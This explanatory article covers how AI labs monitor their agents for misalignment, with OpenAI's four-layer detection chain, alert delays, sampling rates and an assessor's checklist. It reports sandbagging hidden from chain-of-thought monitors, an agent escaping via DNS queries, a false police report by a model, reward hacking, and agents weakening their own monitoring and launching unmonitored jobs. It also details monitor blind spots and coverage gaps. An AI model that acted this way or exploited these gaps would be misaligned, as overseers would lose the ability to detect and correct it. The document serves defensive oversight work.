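Operators have to measure each monitor's performance on the turns that reach it. A reviewer that wrongly flags 2% of ordinary turns may wrongly flag a much higher share of the unusual turns that a probe has already flagged.

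Monitors can also run side by side, so that a turn is flagged if either one flags it. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful turns and their misses are independent, only 1% get past both. But monitors that read the same text tend to miss the same things. For example, GPT-6 Astra's CoT usually didn't reveal a decision to underperform on safety research, so a second CoT monitor would probably have missed it too.

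### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a chain of this kind for the company's own agents. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from what OpenAI expects of a model, such as deceiving people, acting without authorisation or manipulating an evaluation. The chain has four layers:

- **Layer 0:** activation probes screen the traffic. OpenAI tunes them to catch as many cases as possible and accepts the false alarms.
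- **Layer 1:** a model reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, CoT and tool use, with the same context that the agent had when it acted.
- **Layer 2:** an investigating agent reconstructs the case. It can check the purpose of an evaluation, read the agent's earlier context windows and run code in an isolated environment. One version looks for security incidents that need intervention, and another for behaviour that alignment researchers should study.
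- **Layer 3:** for sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs, other system records and past incidents before it decides whether to alert a person.

The network logs are valuable because the agent doesn't write them. If the coding agent reports that it tested the repair against a fake payment server, but the log contains a connection to the live provider, the report is wrong. In OpenAI's chain, this comparison comes last, so it can only help with cases the earlier layers have flagged. The shop could add a separate rule that raises an alert whenever its agents connect to the live provider, whatever the transcript contains.

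Some work skips the probes. NDTV Profit and Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology news site, describe the arrangements for different kinds of work:

| Type of work | What the model reviewer reads | When an alert can page someone |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning of the most advanced models | All of it | At any hour |
| Internal use of Codex | All of it | Never, because paging is off |
| Other monitored work | Whatever the probes flag, and a random 5% of the rest | Office hours |

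OpenAI adds the random 5% because it is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. Without the sample, the reviewer would never receive a case that the probes had missed.

Because a turn can last for hours, OpenAI is moving towards checking the first two kinds of work at least every 30 minutes, rather than only when a turn ends or the agent summarises its history.

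Coverage depends on the model as well as the work. Diario TI reports that, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools. For other models that it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, OpenAI monitors most work. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) went further, claiming that the company monitors its frontier models in all internal deployments that use tools.

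The monitors run asynchronously. If a monitor flags a training sample, OpenAI keeps the sample and leaves its reward unchanged, to avoid teaching the model to hide misconduct. But if the grader rewarded the misconduct, the model still learns from that reward, so someone has to repair the task or the grader.

OpenAI also runs a version for outside customers who use its most cyber-capable models with tools. This monitor can pause a conversation, and a business can have alerts sent to its own security team. Unlike the internal system, it doesn't routinely pass cases to OpenAI's staff. It covers only one of two common ways for customers' software to call the models. If a customer has an agreement that OpenAI will retain no data, the monitor may have less context to work with. If the shop used one of these models, it would need to check that its connection was covered and decide who would respond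 to alerts.

### From an alert to a stopped run

When paging is on, high-priority alerts typically reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes. Because of false alarms, OpenAI doesn't page people around the clock for all its work. An alert that arrives at 6 p.m. on a Friday and has to wait for office hours could go unread until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later.

Some critical alerts can already pause the affected work automatically. OpenAI is also working on a safeguard that would pause the work if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. This would be a large improvement, because an agent can currently keep working when someone misses a page.

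Most of the delay in stopping an agent can come after the alert. In the training-run incident of 20 September, the agent reached the internet through DNS queries, which normally look up the addresses of websites. A person was reviewing the case within 18 minutes, but the run continued for roughly two and a half hours. Faster detection could have shortened the run by at most 15 minutes. A pause after 30 minutes would have shortened it much more, provided the system rated the alert as critical and nobody dismissed it.

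OpenAI's replay of the July Hugging Face incident produced an alert more than 30 hours before the break-in, but it tested only detection. OpenAI also did the reconstruction itself, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation.

The 30 hours would be enough only if someone acted on the alert. The July agents were in an evaluation, and evaluations seem to fall under the office-hours rule. If the same alert arrived on a Friday evening and didn't trigger an automatic pause, the 63-hour wait would be about twice the 30 hours available. The replay would be more convincing if OpenAI repeated it as an unannounced weekend drill and measured when the agents stopped.

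The original failure was mainly a gap in coverage. Diario TI reports that the incident began in internal cybersecurity evaluations where OpenAI's misalignment monitors weren't running. In its August report on the incident, OpenAI argued that the guardrails it already used in production would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. If so, the company had a good enough detector in July but wasn't using it in those evaluations.

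### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

According to Diario TI's (2026) summary of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covers the system as of 15 July, Anthropic uses automated monitors to review transcripts of internal use after the fact. These run on weaker models than the ones they monitor. A separate monitor searches training data for reward hacking, and Anthropic says it doesn't train its models against that monitor. The company says most high-risk internal use takes place where monitors can read it, but gives no percentage.

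The delay between an incident and its discovery can be long. One of Anthropic's models sent a false report to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and the company discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September.

METR's examination of another incident, involving Claude Mythos 5, suggests that what a monitor reads can matter more than how many layers follow it. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the CoT and about 50% when it couldn't. The UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-6.2 Astra as a monitor supports the same conclusion. These two results strengthen the case for pairing a monitor that reads the CoT with one that doesn't, though they don't establish a general rule. In the Mythos incident, investigating every action that either monitor flagged would have covered at least about half of the actions.

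Google DeepMind's roadmap of 18 June 2026 is more of a plan. It treats agents as possible insider threats, like employees who might be disloyal. It borrows from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and proposes three measures of monitoring: coverage, detection and response time.

DeepMind says a prototype reviewed about a million coding-agent tasks asynchronously and became the basis for a live monitor of its Gemini Spark agent. Most of the flagged events were misunderstandings or overeager behaviour, not hostile intent. This helps in deciding how to respond to a flag, but doesn't show how many events the prototype missed. An executive told Fortune that parts of the plan are in operation but didn't specify which, and Diario TI found no published outside review.

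Outside reviewers found that some agent traffic escaped monitoring at both OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026) reports an estimate that about 6% to 25% of the relevant traffic at OpenAI went unmonitored in July. Outside reviewers also found that human review at Anthropic ran days late.

### What random sampling can find

Anthropic reviews part of its internal traffic only through a 0.2% sample, and its incidents in cybersecurity evaluations occurred in that part of the traffic. OpenAI's 5% sample is instead a second check on traffic that the probes have already screened.

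If a monitor samples a share s of the traffic and an agent repeats some behaviour n times, the chance of sampling it at least once is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

| Times the behaviour occurs | 5% sample | 0.2% sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 64% | 4% |
| 100 | 99% | 18% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 86% |

The behaviour has to occur 59 times at the 5% rate, or 1,497 times at the 0.2% rate, for a 95% chance of sampling it at least once. Either rate can reveal widespread behaviour, such as editing tests in hundreds of projects, but is unlikely to catch a single unauthorised payment.

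The formula assumes that the system selects each occurrence independently and with the same probability. That assumption would be wrong if the system sampled whole runs and all 20 occurrences were in one run. The chance of finding any of them would then be 5% or 0.2%.

The reviewer also has to recognise the behaviour when it reads a sampled case. If it catches 90% of sampled cases and its misses are independent, the 64% falls to about 60%. If it doesn't recognise this kind of behaviour at all, the chance of detection is zero however often the agent repeats it.

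Sampling is more useful for measuring the probe than for catching the harmful turns it misses. In the shop's original chain, the probe clears 949,150 turns, including 100 harmful ones. A 5% sample would send about 47,500 of these to the reviewer, including about five harmful ones. The remaining checks would escalate about four of those five to a person. This would raise the total caught from 729 to 733 and cost about $1,400 more.

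But those four cases let the shop estimate how many the probe missed. The sample includes 5% of the missed cases, and the reviewer and investigator together catch 81% of those, so the estimate is 4 / (0.05 × 0.81), or about 99. With only four cases, this estimate is rough. Its 95% interval runs from about 27 to 253, so the probe's recall could be from 78% to 97%. To narrow that range, the shop could pool several years of samples or, better, take a larger sample for a few weeks.

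### Keeping monitoring outside the agent's authority

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its monitoring during routine engineering work and sometimes launched new jobs without it, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). Monitoring settings must therefore be outside the agent's control and apply automatically to whatever the agent launches.

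The shop's coding agent probably runs with the developer's permissions, so it can change any setting the developer can. The shop should keep the monitor's configuration, the list of alert recipients and the monitor's tests under a separate account. No instruction in a task, whether from the developer or another agent, should be able to alter them. If the developer needs a change, someone else can make it through that account.

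The same separation has to cover new jobs. If each script or subagent has to request its own monitoring, one will eventually run without it. The service that starts jobs can attach a monitor to each one by default and block any job that lacks one. The shop could also route all model requests through one service, much like OpenAI's Control Room, that rejects requests from unmonitored jobs. A broken monitor would then stop work, so the shop needs a quick way to repair it.

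OpenAI has updated Auto-review with specific instructions to block attempts to disable misalignment monitoring. That should help, but Auto-review is a model and misses some bad actions. OpenAI also plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of each category of work, meaning a documented argument that the monitoring is adequate, and to automatically terminate any work that doesn't meet this requirement. This plan seems stronger because it doesn't depend on a reviewer recognising a bad change among thousands of ordinary ones.

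### An assessor's checklist

DeepMind's three measures are a good start for judging a monitoring system. An assessor also needs to know how much work the system creates for people and whether old results still apply.

**1. What share of the traffic do the monitors cover?** The total must come from a source other than the monitor's own records, which leave out any traffic that never reached it. The shop could use its model provider's bill. If the provider charged for a million model calls and the monitor read 800,000, coverage is 80%. With 72.9% recall, the chain then catches about 58% of harmful actions, if they are equally common in the unmonitored traffic. The Hugging Face incident suggests they may be more common there.

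The assessor should break the figure down by type of work, because 95% coverage overall could still leave out every cybersecurity evaluation. The list should include subagents, scheduled jobs and anything agents launch. An outsider needs considerable access to check all this. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks of work with OpenAI's code, monitor prompts and configuration, plus interviews with about a dozen researchers and engineers.

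**2. How many planted cases reach a person?** Nobody knows how many harmful runs the monitors miss in ordinary traffic, so the assessor has to plant a known number. These can be recordings of past incidents or staged runs in a test environment. The shop could plant 50 runs in which an agent edits the payment test or uses a fake live key. If 45 reach a person, recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 78% to 97%. The assessor should record which layer lost each of the other five, because a probe that misses a case needs a different fix from an investigator that dismisses it.

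Some planted cases should come from people who didn't build the monitor. METR (2026) reports that its exercise at Anthropic produced agent trajectories with covert attacks, which are suitable as planted cases. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, but its October post didn't include the detection rates, according to Diario TI. Without those rates, outsiders can't tell how much the four layers catch.

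**3. How many false alarms does each reviewer get?** Reviewers' workload depends on the volume of traffic as well as the false positive rate. If 30 alerts arrive each day, each takes 20 minutes to review, and a reviewer can spend four hours a day on them, the team needs three reviewers (30 × 20 = 600 minutes, against 240 minutes per person). With fewer, alerts will wait or reviewers will rush. The assessor can also use the planted cases to detect rushing, by counting the ones that reviewers see and dismiss.

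**4. How long does it take to raise an alert, and then to stop the agent?** The assessor should measure the time from the action to the alert separately from the time from the alert to the stop, because different people and systems are responsible for each. The second measurement should end only when the agent's scripts and subagents have also stopped. Averages can hide the worst delays, so some drills should be held at night and at weekends. The acceptable delay depends on the harm. An hour may be fine if the agent edited a test, but a payment needs a synchronous gate however fast the alerts are.

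**5. Has anyone repeated the tests since the last model change?** A new agent model may write less in its CoT or misbehave in new ways, and a probe has to be rechecked on the new model's activations. Changing the monitor model can also change the results. OpenAI found that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on GPT-5.6 Terra or Luna, but acknowledges that it had optimised the monitoring prompt for Sol. A team that changes the monitor model should therefore adjust the prompt before comparing results.

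Rerunning the same planted cases lets developers compare versions, but the cases become less useful as developers tune their monitors to them and agents change. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment and with adversarial audits, in which testers actively search for failures. The shop could similarly keep 50 old cases and write 20 new ones for each release.

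Repairs also need retesting. METR first wrote in its summary of its work at OpenAI that the company had fixed all the flaws, then corrected "all" to "most" a week later. The shop should therefore rerun the planted case that exposed a flaw before marking the flaw as fixed.
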